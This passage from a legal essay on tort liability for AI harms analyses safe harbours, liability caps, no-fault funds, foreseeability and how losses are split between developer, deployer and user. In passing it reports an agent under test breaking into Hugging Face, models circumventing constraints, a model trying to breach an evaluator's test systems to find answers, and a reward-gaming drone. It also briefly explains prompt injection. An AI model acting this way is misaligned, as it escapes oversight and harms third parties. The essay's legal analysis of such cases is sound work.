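Ball also worries about open-weight models. He expects that any liability would in practice be strict for developers who publish their models, because they could always protect a model better by keeping it closed. That goes too far. Reasonable care does not mean the greatest possible care, and a court using the Hand formula could count the benefits of openness as part of the burden of keeping a model closed. Ball also points out that victims tend to sue the richest firm involved, which weakens the concern that liability would fall hardest on small developers.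 In his example, if Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it was to blame. A small developer would face fewer lawsuits, though a single one might ruin it.

Ball's most persuasive objection is that judges and juries without special expertise would write the first AI safety standards, in whatever order cases reached them. Most cases settle and so produce no precedent. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier would let norms for AI form before the law establishes who is liable. That would give courts norms to apply, but victims would bear the losses in the meantime, and norms that form under those conditions are likely to favor developers.

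### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects firms that meet certain conditions from some kinds of liability. Under Ball's version, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers. A developer could join one and accept yearly audits, and in return nobody could sue it in tort over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission withdrew a private body's licence, every developer the body had certified would lose protection, so a careful firm would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier.

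A victim of misuse would get nothing from a certified developer that had been merely careless. Often the only other person to sue would be a criminal who has no money or can't be found.

In the previous section's example, an AI agent dismissed a clinic patient's allergy alert. Ball's proposal would not change that patient's position, because nobody misused the agent. Suppose the patient's losses are $1.2 million in medical bills and lost earnings and $800,000 for pain and suffering, and that no test could have revealed the agent's tendency to dismiss such alerts. Under ordinary negligence law, the patient would get nothing from the developer.

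Rachum-Twaig's safe harbour is aimed at surprises like this one. It has three conditions:

- the developer or operator monitors the system for abnormal behaviour, and warns people who might be harmed;
- the system has an emergency brake, so that somebody can shut it down;
- the developer keeps supporting the system and repairs faults as they appear.

A firm that failed to meet these conditions would be presumed negligent, and the patient could recover the full $2 million. If the firm met them, product liability would not apply, and the patient would have to prove negligence and would probably recover nothing.

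This scheme's advantage is that a firm can prepare for surprises without predicting them. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, which suggests that OpenAI would have struggled to meet the monitoring condition. But being able to stop a system is little use when the harm takes seconds, and the patient's payment would depend on precautions that might not have helped. A fixed list of precautions also gives developers little reason to invent better ones.

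### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law that Henson would adapt to AI, currently requires $500 million of private insurance for each large reactor site. All operators share a second layer of up to about $158 million per reactor, payable at no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide more than $15 billion, which is also the limit of the industry's liability. The Act commits Congress to consider further compensation for a larger disaster, but does not guarantee it.

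The second layer partly addresses the objection that insurers cannot price unforeseeable harm. Operators pay into it only after an accident, so nobody has to estimate the cost in advance. It works less well for an industry with few firms. Ten AI developers contributing on the same terms would provide only about $2.1 billion, including one $500 million policy.

A direct copy of the Act might not help the clinic's patient. Operators give up their defences only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and regulators decided that even the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify. An injury to one patient certainly wouldn't, so the patient would be left with ordinary tort law. If the patient were injured in a disaster that did qualify, they could recover the full $2 million without proving fault, as long as total losses stayed below the cap. If losses were ten times the cap and everyone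 received the same proportion of their loss, the patient would get $200,000.

The main objection to the cap is that it subsidizes developers. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion, which makes the expected loss $100 million. With a $15 billion cap, developers would expect to pay only $1.5 million, leaving the public with $98.5 million. A $10 million precaution that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the developers only $750,000. Without the cap, a single developer with $300 billion to lose would save $15 million and so would buy the precaution.

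Weil rejects the model largely for this reason. He thinks it makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent disasters. He adds that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so the public can rely on rules where the cap weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. Nobody knows how to write equivalent rules for very capable AI. But the Act guarantees victims money up to the cap, whereas unlimited liability is worth little to them if the firm is bankrupt.

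### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund pays victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The US Congress created one for vaccines in 1986, during the price rises described in *Brown*, and funds it with a tax on each dose. Ball estimates that the fund delivers about 85% of its money to victims, compared with roughly 50% for tort litigation, where the rest goes to lawyers and administration.

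A fund for AI would help the clinic's patient more reliably than any other scheme described here. The vaccine fund covers medical costs and lost earnings but caps payment for pain and suffering at $250,000, so on those terms the patient would receive $1.45 million. The vaccine fund also presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time. An unforeseen AI harm would not be on any list, so the patient would have to prove that the agent caused the injury, but not why it dismissed the alert.

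In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar scheme for robots. Producers would buy compulsory insurance, a fund would compensate victims, and producers that contributed to it might have limited liability. A public register would link each robot to its fund.

Rachum-Twaig doubts that such schemes would work for AI in general. Car insurance is mostly local, but an American company might make a robot that a British firm operates for a customer in Japan, and every country involved would need to adopt the scheme. It is also unclear who should pay the premiums. A fund may also lead to more accidents, because firms would no longer fear being sued. Charging developers according to their past accidents would reduce that problem, but a new developer would have no record.

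### Regulation first

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) proposes making regulation the main way of controlling frontier AI and using tort law to fill the gaps. Tort law works poorly when a harm is too large for any firm to pay for, or too diffuse to sue over, such as election interference. A fraud victim may never learn that the thief used AI. The firms most eager to release a model may also be those that most underestimate its dangers, in which case the threat of lawsuits deters them least.

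Negligence law can also discourage developers from investigating risks, because the records might later help a victim prove that they knew about them. In the abstract of his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, noting that society relies heavily on developers to discover these risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate.

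Weil replies that regulators know less about the technology than developers do. Regulators would mostly require established precautions, which a firm that expected to pay for accidents would take anyway. Strict liability also rewards a developer for inventing a precaution that no regulator has thought of. A jury can also use what the accident revealed, which a regulator writing rules beforehand cannot.

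This argument is strong against detailed technical rules but weaker against requiring developers to test their models, report what they find and let outsiders check, because a regulator can order tests without knowing what they will reveal. Weil accepts that liability does not work well if a disaster is likely to come without smaller accidents first, and that some harms need direct regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues want to keep tort law even once AI is regulated, because courts can judge new situations case by case and an industry would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

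Regulation alone would not compensate the clinic's patient, because fines normally go to the government. Regulators might have made the developer search harder, but if the tendency was undiscoverable, the patient would still lose a negligence claim. Some legislatures might also make following the rules a complete defence, which would worsen the patient's chances. The developer could then escape liability even for a tendency it had carelessly missed, provided no rule had required it to look.

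## Whether a harm nobody predicted can still be foreseeable

Negligence law, American design-defect law and even the Restatement's rule on abnormally dangerous activities all excuse a developer if the harm was unforeseeable. A harm can be foreseeable even if nobody predicted it, because the test is only whether a reasonable person in the developer's place would have recognised a risk of that kind of harm. The result therefore depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm.

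### Burning oil, a paraffin lamp and a rat

In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour while refuelling. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing another ship. Their manager stopped the work, decided the oil was not a fire risk, and let them start again. About two days later the oil caught fire, probably because hot metal had fallen on a floating rag, and the wharf burned.

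The wharf's owner sued the company that had chartered the *Wagon Mound*. According to Casebriefs' *Overseas Tankship (U.K.) Ltd. v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd*, the trial judge found that the company could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, but awarded damages anyway. He was following a 1921 English case that made careless people liable for every direct result of their actions. The Privy Council abandoned that rule in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound*, and found for the company. A careless defendant is now liable only for kinds of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, which anyone could have foreseen, but that did not make the company liable for the fire.

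The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire sued separately, and in 1966 the Privy Council held the same company liable to them. Their evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known that the oil could catch fire, though this was unlikely, and that stopping the spill would have cost nothing. The wharf's owner had little reason to offer such evidence in the earlier case. It would have suggested that the owner's welders were careless to work above the oil, and at that time a claimant's own carelessness defeated the whole claim. The Privy Council therefore treated the same fire as unforeseeable in the first case and foreseeable in the second. Claims against AI developers could depend on the evidence in the same way, and the developer usually holds most of it.

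In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a House of Lords case, workers had left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. *Remoteness of Damages* sets out the rival descriptions of the accident.

The boy's lawyers argued that a lamp, a known source of danger, had burned him. The other side argued that nobody could have expected an explosion with a thirty-foot flame, and that this was different in kind from anything a small lamp might do. The House of Lords found for the boy, because a burn was foreseeable even though the explosion was not.

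In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a young man in Mississippi was cleaning a coin-operated machine with petrol in a small room where a gas heater was burning. A rat ran out of the machine with petrol on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back. The vapour exploded and killed the young man. The state's highest court upheld an award against his employer. Using petrol near an open flame is careless because it may start a fire, and liability does not depend on what carries the flame.

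Courts sometimes choose the narrower description. In *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a lid slipped into a vat of molten chemical at an English factory. A splash was foreseeable, but the injury came a minute or two later, when the heat caused an unsuspected reaction in the lid and the liquid erupted, burning a worker. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, so the worker recovered nothing. This is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, since a known source of heat burned the victim in both cases.

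One can better judge whether two harms are of the same kind by asking which dangers a careful person would have had in mind when deciding what precautions to take. Asking whether the same precaution would prevent both is less reliable, because stopping the spill in Sydney would have prevented both the fouled slipways and the fire, even though these were different kinds of harm.

Published documents can help show that a kind of harm from AI was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan quotes a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which developers said they had seen models circumvent constraints and take "reckless excessive measures" to finish difficult tasks. A 2025 California law on frontier AI defines catastrophic risk to include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. By July 2026, a developer could hardly argue that a break-in by its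 own agent was a kind of harm nobody had considered, even if nobody expected Hugging Face to be the victim.

### Blaming the tiger

A developer might admit that it was careless but argue that the model's own behaviour was a superseding cause of the harm (an intervening event that relieves a defendant of liability). *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) discusses the suggestion that a learning system could become so unpredictable after its sale that its behaviour would count as a superseding cause.

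Older cases give this idea some support. In 1910 a Kentucky court considered a case in which a railway had carelessly spilled petrol into a street, where it exploded. The court ruled that the railway would be liable if a man had ignited the petrol while lighting his cigar, but not if he had thrown the match on purpose. But Kowert finds that the doctrine is disappearing, and expects courts to ask the ordinary questions about foreseeability and then divide the blame by percentages.

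An intervening act also does not excuse a defendant who was careless in failing to guard against that act. Kowert quotes Judge Posner's example of a zoo that lets a tiger escape and cannot blame the tiger for mauling people. This is a strong argument against the defense in cases like the Hugging Face breach. Developers isolate a model under test because they do not know what it will do. If they isolate it carelessly and it does something unexpected on the open internet, that is the danger the isolation was meant to prevent.

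Kowert was mainly concerned with systems that keep learning from their surroundings, such as a robot butler that picks up its owner's racism and attacks a delivery driver. If a model does not change after release, its developer has less room to argue that someone else taught it the harmful behavior.

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing models with people. The law does not excuse people for a pattern of erratic behaviour, and Rane argues that it should not excuse a model's "human handlers" either. One case Rane uses is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack beside his neighbour's land and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the fire burned down the neighbour's cottages. The court judged him by the standard of a reasonable person, however poor his own judgement was.

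A record of erratic behaviour can count against a developer, because it is a warning of more to come. But knowing that a model is erratic does not make every harm it might cause foreseeable, because the warning has to be about a particular kind of danger. In the first *Wagon Mound* case, the fire was not foreseeable just because oil was known to make a mess.

### Whether releasing an unpredictable model can be careless

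Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan disagree about what happens when a developer has taken every known precaution. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures result from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", and that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" in these cases because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution the developer should have taken. This extends Weil's earlier point that courts ask whether an SUV driver was texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk.

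Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have decided not to release the model. He thinks it is natural to call it a lack of care to release a model with a large remaining risk. Courts can hold that doing something at all was careless, even if economists would call the decision a choice of activity level. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at a ground where they cannot avoid creating a substantial risk.

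Ramakrishnan accepts that judges block some claims of this sort. Few judges would let a jury decide whether a driver should have taken a shorter route to the shops instead of a prettier one, because society tolerates the extra risk of the longer drive. He does not think society tolerates releasing a dangerous AI system on the excuse that nobody can predict or prevent the harm. Judges usually tell juries only to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and he doubts juries would accept this excuse. A developer that offered it might even have to pay punitive damages for reckless indifference.

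He also looked for a case in which an AI developer had answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by saying nobody could have predicted or prevented it, but found none. Developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. In *Raine*, for example, OpenAI said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

Weil's claim is too strong, since withholding a model is a precaution that would have prevented the harm. But Ramakrishnan's own cases show that this point may not help a victim much. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a woman hit by a cricket ball lost her case against the club. Balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years, so the risk to her was too small to make playing there careless. Under *Lance*, a drug company is liable only if it knew, or should have known, how harmful its drug was.

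Suppose that releasing a model would bring $2 billion of benefits but, even after every known precaution, would carry a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, which is less than the benefits, so the release is not careless, and if the harm happens the victims bear all of it. If the chance were 30%, the expected harm would be $3 billion, so the release would be careless and the victims could recover. Ramakrishnan is therefore right about models that should never have been released, but Weil is right that negligence law does not compensate the victims of an unavoidable failure in a model that was worth releasing.

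This calculation also requires a probability estimate that may not exist. If nobody knows how a model might fail, a victim will struggle to prove that the chance of harm was 30% rather than 1%. Even a victim who proved this could recover only for the kinds of harm that made the release careless.

The lack of pleadings is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the lawsuits so far concern chatbots and suicide, a danger that developers say they tested for, so their obvious defence was that they had been careful. Developers also have commercial reasons not to tell a court that they cannot predict what their products will do. A claim over the Hugging Face breach would be a better test.

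### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred one version of the unpredictability defence. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which began as Assembly Bill 316, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, said that AI had already coaxed children into self-harm and even suicide (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

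Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls California's ban on this defence "narrow but targeted" and says some developers had tried it. Air Canada made a similar argument in a Canadian case that Rane mentions. After its chatbot gave a customer false information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline liable.

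The California section leaves every other defence in place. It expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people, so a developer can still argue that the harm would have happened anyway, that nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm, or that the user was partly to blame. The victim still has to prove negligence or a defective product.

The section therefore stops a developer from arguing that the model's independent decision was a superseding cause, but not from arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. The two arguments may sound much alike in practice, because a developer could probably still describe how independently the model acted to show that nobody could have foreseen the harm. For catastrophic harm, the Future of Life Institute's model bill would also bar the argument that a model behaved unexpectedly.

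### Four questions from the older law

 Taken together, the law on dangerous animals and the law on ultrahazardous activities suggest four questions:

1. Did people know of this kind of danger, or could they have known?
2. Does the danger remain even when everyone takes reasonable care?
3. Did the defendant expose others to an uncommon danger?
4. Is the harm of the kind that made the animal or activity dangerous?

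No court uses these questions as a single test. The second comes only from the law on ultrahazardous activities and does not matter for wild animals; an elephant's keeper is liable even if a stronger cage would have prevented the accident.

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the defendant pays for accidents that nobody could have predicted or prevented, so unpredictability shifts the loss from the victim to the defendant. If people could not have known of the danger, unpredictability excuses the defendant. If they could have known of it but one of the other answers is no, unpredictability does not change liability, and the victim usually has to prove negligence or a defective product, as after a more predictable accident.

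| Case | Known kind of danger? | Remains after care? | Uncommon danger? | Harm of that kind? | Effect of unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False advice about mushrooms | Yes | Partly | No | No | Leaves liability where it was |
| Breach by an agent under test | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Only if physical | Usually leaves it; may shift it |
| Misuse of a dangerous capability | Yes | Yes | Yes, for now | Yes, if physical | May shift it |
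| Harm of an unimagined kind | No | Unknown | Unknown | No | Excuses |

#### False advice about mushrooms

Suppose a chatbot tells a forager that a death cap is safe to eat, and she eats it and needs a liver transplant. Nobody could have predicted that particular answer, but developers know that chatbots get facts wrong, and a mistake about wild mushrooms can obviously poison someone. So the developer cannot excuse itself by saying it did not expect this mistake.

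Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity would not apply either, because chatbots are in common use and advice to eat something poisonous is not what makes frontier models abnormally dangerous. The forager would have to show that the developer was careless or that the chatbot was defective.

She might well succeed. Suppose the chatbot answers a million questions a year about wild mushrooms, one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, and one in 20 of those leads to a poisoning that costs $1 million. That makes five poisonings a year. If the developer could prevent four of them by spending $500,000 to stop the chatbot from confirming that any wild mushroom is safe, it would be careless not to. If it had taken this precaution and she was the one victim it didn't protect, she would probably lose a negligence claim.

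#### A breach by an agent under test

Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skills, and the agent escapes and breaks into a hospital's computers. Developers know that agents under test may look for ways to cheat. Porcaro notes that in July 2026, AISI reported that a model had tried to breach AISI's own test systems to find the answers to an impossible benchmark. A developer that runs such a test after that report cannot call an escape unforeseeable, whichever organization the agent attacks.

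It is harder to decide whether the danger would remain despite reasonable care. The hospital can sue in negligence if better isolation would have stopped the agent, even though nobody predicted what the agent would do. But if the agent found a way out that no careful tester would have known to close, the hospital would bear the loss under negligence law.

In that situation, unpredictability is a reason to shift the loss to the developer. Very few firms run such tests, and the tests are dangerous because they can lead to a break-in. Under the existing American rule, however, the loss would shift only if the breach caused physical harm, for instance by disabling equipment that a patient needed. If the agent only copied data, the hospital would still have to prove negligence.

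#### A user's misuse of a dangerous capability

Suppose a customer gets past a hosted model's safeguards and uses the model to attack a water company, and contaminated water makes people ill. The developer could not have known which customer would do this, but developers measure dangerous capabilities because they expect somebody to misuse them. Ramakrishnan reports that OpenAI said in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

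The customer's crime would not necessarily relieve the developer of liability, since safeguards exist to stop such crimes. Some danger also remains after reasonable care, because no safeguard is perfect. Both points support shifting the loss to the developer, but only if a court treats a developer that hosts a model as carrying on the dangerous activity, not just selling a tool. If the court saw the developer as a seller, the victims would have to prove that its safeguards were carelessly weak.

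The danger may also soon become common. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that open-source Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half.

None of this applies to ordinary capabilities. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches coding so well that a novice learns to hack and steals from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Teaching people to code is not abnormally dangerous, so the developer would not be strictly liable for the theft.

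#### A harm of a kind no one had imagined

Any example of an unimagined harm given in advance has to be hypothetical. Suppose that listening to a particular synthetic voice for several hours a day permanently damages some people's hearing, even at low volume, and that no scientist had reason to suspect it would.

Unpredictability would normally excuse the developer. A negligence claim would fail under *The Wagon Mound*, and the Restatement's rule on abnormally dangerous activities requires a foreseeable risk. Victims could argue that the harm was foreseeable by describing it as "physical injury from a consumer product", but a description that broad would make almost every injury foreseeable. They would have a stronger claim under the older English cases about creosote and exploding chemicals, which held defendants liable for dangers that nobody had known about. In Europe, they could claim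 for a defective product unless the developer proved the development-risk defence.

The excuse would last only until doctors began to report hearing loss among people who used the voice. The developer would then have to investigate. If it kept selling the voice without doing so, it could be liable to people who lost their hearing after that.

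## Whether the developer, the deployer or the user should pay

Several firms may be involved in the same AI system, so a court that does not excuse a harm must still decide which of them pays. One firm may own a frontier model, a second may deploy it, and a third may be giving it instructions when it causes damage. Animal cases seldom raise this problem because the keeper is usually one person or household.

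### Looking for the keeper

In the clinic patient's case, suppose a software company built the prescription agent on a frontier developer's model and sells it to clinics. The software company is the deployer, and the clinic is the user.

When the agent dismisses the allergy alert, the clinic's staff are best placed to stop the order, if they notice. The deployer set the agent's permissions months earlier, including whether it may close an alert without asking anyone. The developer runs the model on its own servers and could in principle block the request, but it does not know that this patient exists.

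The developer knows most about the model's tendencies, because it trained and tested the model and can hear complaints from every deployer. Only the developer can retrain the model. The deployer can rewrite the agent's instructions or remove a permission, while the clinic can do little except check the agent's work or stop using it. All three profit, and although the developer may earn only a few cents per order, it earns them from many deployers.

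Control is therefore a reason to hold the clinic and the deployer liable, and knowledge is a reason to hold the developer liable. The legal writer Hilyard Nichols would treat the developer as the owner and allow it one harmful incident before strict liability begins. Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, a 2026 comment in the Arizona State Law Journal, objects that a model does no harm until a customer opens the program. That is wrong for models that developers run themselves, as the Hugging Face breach showed. But Pearson also recognises that the customer makes a poor keeper, because people who can identify a vicious dog may not notice when a chatbot is inventing facts.

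### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. That party will then take precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi added that a court only has to decide who is best placed to compare these costs and act on the answer, without working out the right precaution itself.

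Suppose it would cost the developer $3 million to train out the prescription agent's tendency to wrongly dismiss alerts, and each deployer $20,000 to have a pharmacist confirm every dismissal. If 40 deployers use the model for prescriptions and the tendency doesn't matter in other uses, they can prevent the harm for $800,000 in total, so they should bear the loss. But if the model dismisses warnings of every kind and 5,000 deployers each need a safeguard, the safeguards would cost $100 million. The developer could then prevent the harm for less, so it should bear the loss.

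When nobody has yet noticed an AI system's harmful behaviour, the cost of finding it also matters in deciding who should pay. This usually favours making the developer pay, because one search by the developer serves every deployer.

With a hosted model, the developer is normally the least-cost avoider of harm from the model's general tendencies, while the deployer is normally the least-cost avoider of harm from dangers specific to its own task. This changes if the deployer has fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on its own examples. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on even harmless-looking examples could weaken a model's safeguards. A court could run the same prescriptions through the original and the altered model. If the altered model dismissed alerts and the original did not, the deployer would have had the better chance to catch the problem.

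A developer that releases a model's weights cannot repair or recall the copies. It is the least-cost avoider of harms that testing before release would have revealed, but whoever runs a copy can better deal with dangers discovered later. Product liability may not apply to such a developer. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil says that American product liability would not cover free models or a model that a firm fine-tuned for a single customer.

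A developer that uses its own model internally is also the deployer and the user. OpenAI, for example, could not blame a careless customer for the Hugging Face breach.

### For and against making the deployer pay

The deployer chose to let software handle prescriptions and decided how much it could do alone. If the deployer had hired a person to do the same work, it would usually have to pay for that person's mistakes. The patient can also find the deployer fairly easily, but may never learn whose model the service used. A deployer that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to buy a safer model.

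The main objection to making the deployer pay is that it cannot inspect what it is buying. With a hosted model, the deployer sends text to a service and gets text back. It can test the answers, but it normally cannot see the training records or the results of the developer's private tests, and the developer may replace the version the deployer tested.

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, Dean Ball asks whether small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all these risks. One of his examples is a prompt injection attack, in which a stranger hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a webpage. Another is an AI sales agent that defames a rival business while trying to win a customer.

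A deployer can limit what an agent does without understanding why the agent does it, so the objection is weaker than it first appears. The software company did not need to know how the model worked internally to require a pharmacist's approval. A deployer has a better excuse when no sensible restriction would have prevented the harm, as when a sales agent that is supposed to talk freely to customers invents a scandal about a competitor.

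### Why users miss the errors

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, starts from the view that professionals should not escape their duty of care by "buying a fancier computer". Selbst still expects AI to make negligence claims against them very hard for injured people to win.

The argument concerns tools that advise a person who then decides. When AI copies an ordinary human skill, such as recognising a bus, anyone watching can see when it fails. But many advisory tools look for patterns that people cannot find. If such a tool suggests a rare disease that a doctor had ruled out, she has no reliable way to tell which of them is wrong, and there would be little reason to buy the tool if she always could.

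A clearer explanation of an AI tool's reasoning sometimes helps users judge its output. Rich Caruana and colleagues built a model to predict deaths from pneumonia, and found that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the hospital's data was real, probably because people with asthma sought help sooner and received emergency treatment. Doctors could see that treating these patients as low-risk would be dangerous. But Selbst points out that if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, they would have had no basis for accepting or rejecting the link.

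Once a court accepts that using a diagnostic tool was reasonable, it can hardly call the doctor careless for missing an error that no doctor could detect. Selbst concludes that the choice in such cases is between strict liability for the user and no liability. Ordinary foreseeability does not solve the problem, because everyone can foresee that the tool will sometimes be wrong, but the doctor needs to know whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

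Users also miss errors they could have seen. Some partly automated cars drive themselves until they get into difficulty and then hand control back to a person whose attention has wandered. Medical software can produce so many warnings that doctors start to ignore them. A court could excuse these lapses because most people would make them, or demand a level of attention that few people can keep up.

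The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure a "liability sponge". Selbst gives the example of the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The driver faced criminal charges for failing to prevent the crash. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, raises the same concern about human oversight requirements, such as those in the EU's AI Act. An overseer is in breach of duty from the start if nobody can reliably do the job.

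Selbst's account of users covers only part of what frontier models now do, because it relies on a person to catch very strange behaviour. In one example, engineers were training a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back to the centre, so it learned that leaving the circle was the fastest way there. A human pilot advised to leave the circle would have ignored the advice. An agent that carries out its own decisions has no such pilot, so its user may have even less chance to prevent an accident.

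### A negligence shield for users

Pearson agrees that users cannot foresee much of what AI will do, so he would protect them from negligence claims. His example is an elderly blogger whose AI tool invents a scandal about someone. The blogger publishes it in good faith, the post spreads, and the victim sues.

Under Pearson's proposal, the blogger would be liable only for recklessness, meaning that the danger had crossed the blogger's mind and the blogger ignored it. The victim could overcome the shield by proving any one of these:

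- the user had technical expertise in AI;
- the user had already had experience of the same model doing something similar;
- the user had deliberately chosen a model that was obviously designed to be dangerous.

The developer would be liable for the user's negligent misuse unless another firm brought the model to market. That firm would then be liable, because it could teach customers how to use the product at the lowest cost. Pearson also makes a least-cost argument for the shield itself. A nervous user who does not understand the model would have to avoid many harmless requests to be safe, while a developer can block dangerous ones more precisely.

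The shield suits the blogger better than the clinic, which has professional duties and can afford advice. It also gives people a reason to stay ignorant, much as New York's old rule did for dog owners. Pearson suggests that developers could easily remove the shield by making each new user take a tutorial, and counts this as an advantage. But a tutorial can only warn the blogger that AI tools invent things, without showing which story is invented, so the blogger could lose the protection without becoming much better at avoiding the harm.

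Pearson finds some support in *United States v. Cohen* (2024), in which a federal judge declined to punish a lawyer who had cited fictitious cases generated by Google's Bard. The judge thought the lawyer had been negligent, "perhaps even grossly negligent", but had acted in good faith. The case is a weak precedent for the shield because the judge was deciding whether to punish a lawyer, which is a different question from whether an injured stranger should be compensated.

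### Moving the loss after a judgment

The firm that pays a judgment may not bear the whole loss in the end. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full damages from one defendant, which can then seek contribution from the others for anything it paid beyond its own share. Many American states have limited this rule, so that some defendants owe only their own share. If one of those defendants cannot pay, the victim bears that part of the loss.

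Firms can also agree in advance who will pay. An indemnity clause is a promise to cover another firm's losses, and a liability cap limits what one firm can claim from the other. Neither binds anyone who did not sign the contract.

OpenAI promises in its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, to indemnify customers of its programming interface if someone claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. The promise does not apply if the customer ignored relevant safety features or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, among other exceptions. It also excludes features still in testing. Google and Anthropic announced similar promises in late 2023. Because these promises concern intellectual property, they would not help a software company whose agent had injured a patient.

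A 2025 OpenAI services agreement makes business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. OpenAI also makes customers who use agents responsible for what the agents do on their behalf and for supervising them appropriately. Hospitals that use ChatGPT for Healthcare must always verify its information and must not rely "primarily or solely" on it when making decisions about a patient. Selbst says doctors often cannot do this. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which cover shops that supply product listings, cap the company's total liability at $1,000.

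Suppose the prescription agent injures five patients who lose $2 million each. A court finds the developer 60% responsible and the software company 40%, and the patients collect the whole $10 million from the software company. If no contract term applied, the software company could recover $6 million from the developer.

Under contract A, the developer gives no indemnity for injuries and caps all claims, including claims for contribution, at the fees it received over the past year, which were $300,000. Under contract B, the developer promises to cover any claim for injury caused by the model's behaviour, as long as the deployer left the safety features on, as it did here.

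| | Deployer recovers | Deployer finally bears | Developer finally bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant term | $6 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Contract A | $0.3 million | $9.7 million | $0.3 million |
| Contract B | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

Under Contract A, the developer pays only 3% of a loss for which it was 60% responsible. Contract B puts too much of the loss on the developer, since the deployer pays nothing for having let the agent close alerts by itself. A better contract would make each firm pay for the part of the loss it could have prevented. But a small deployer may have to accept the developer's standard terms unless the law limits them, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill would for catastrophic harm.

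Unpredictability can change these figures. A right to contribution normally requires that both firms be liable to the victim. If the developer was not negligent because nobody could have known of the model's tendency, the deployer cannot claim contribution from it and pays the full $10 million under contract A. Contract B would still protect the deployer, because the developer's promise does not depend on fault.

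The deployer's wealth also affects who bears the loss. If it had only $2 million, the patients could collect the other $8 million from the developer under joint and several liability, whatever the contract said. If each firm owed only its own share, the patients would receive $2 million from the deployer and $6 million from the developer, and would lose the remaining $2 million.

### When everyone downstream was careful

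Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule for accidents caused by a robot's decisions. If only the operator was careless, the operator pays for the accident. If only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss. If both were careless, they share the loss under the ordinary negligence rules. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. They call this manufacturer residual liability.

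In their mathematical version, the expected loss is

w × z × p × L / r

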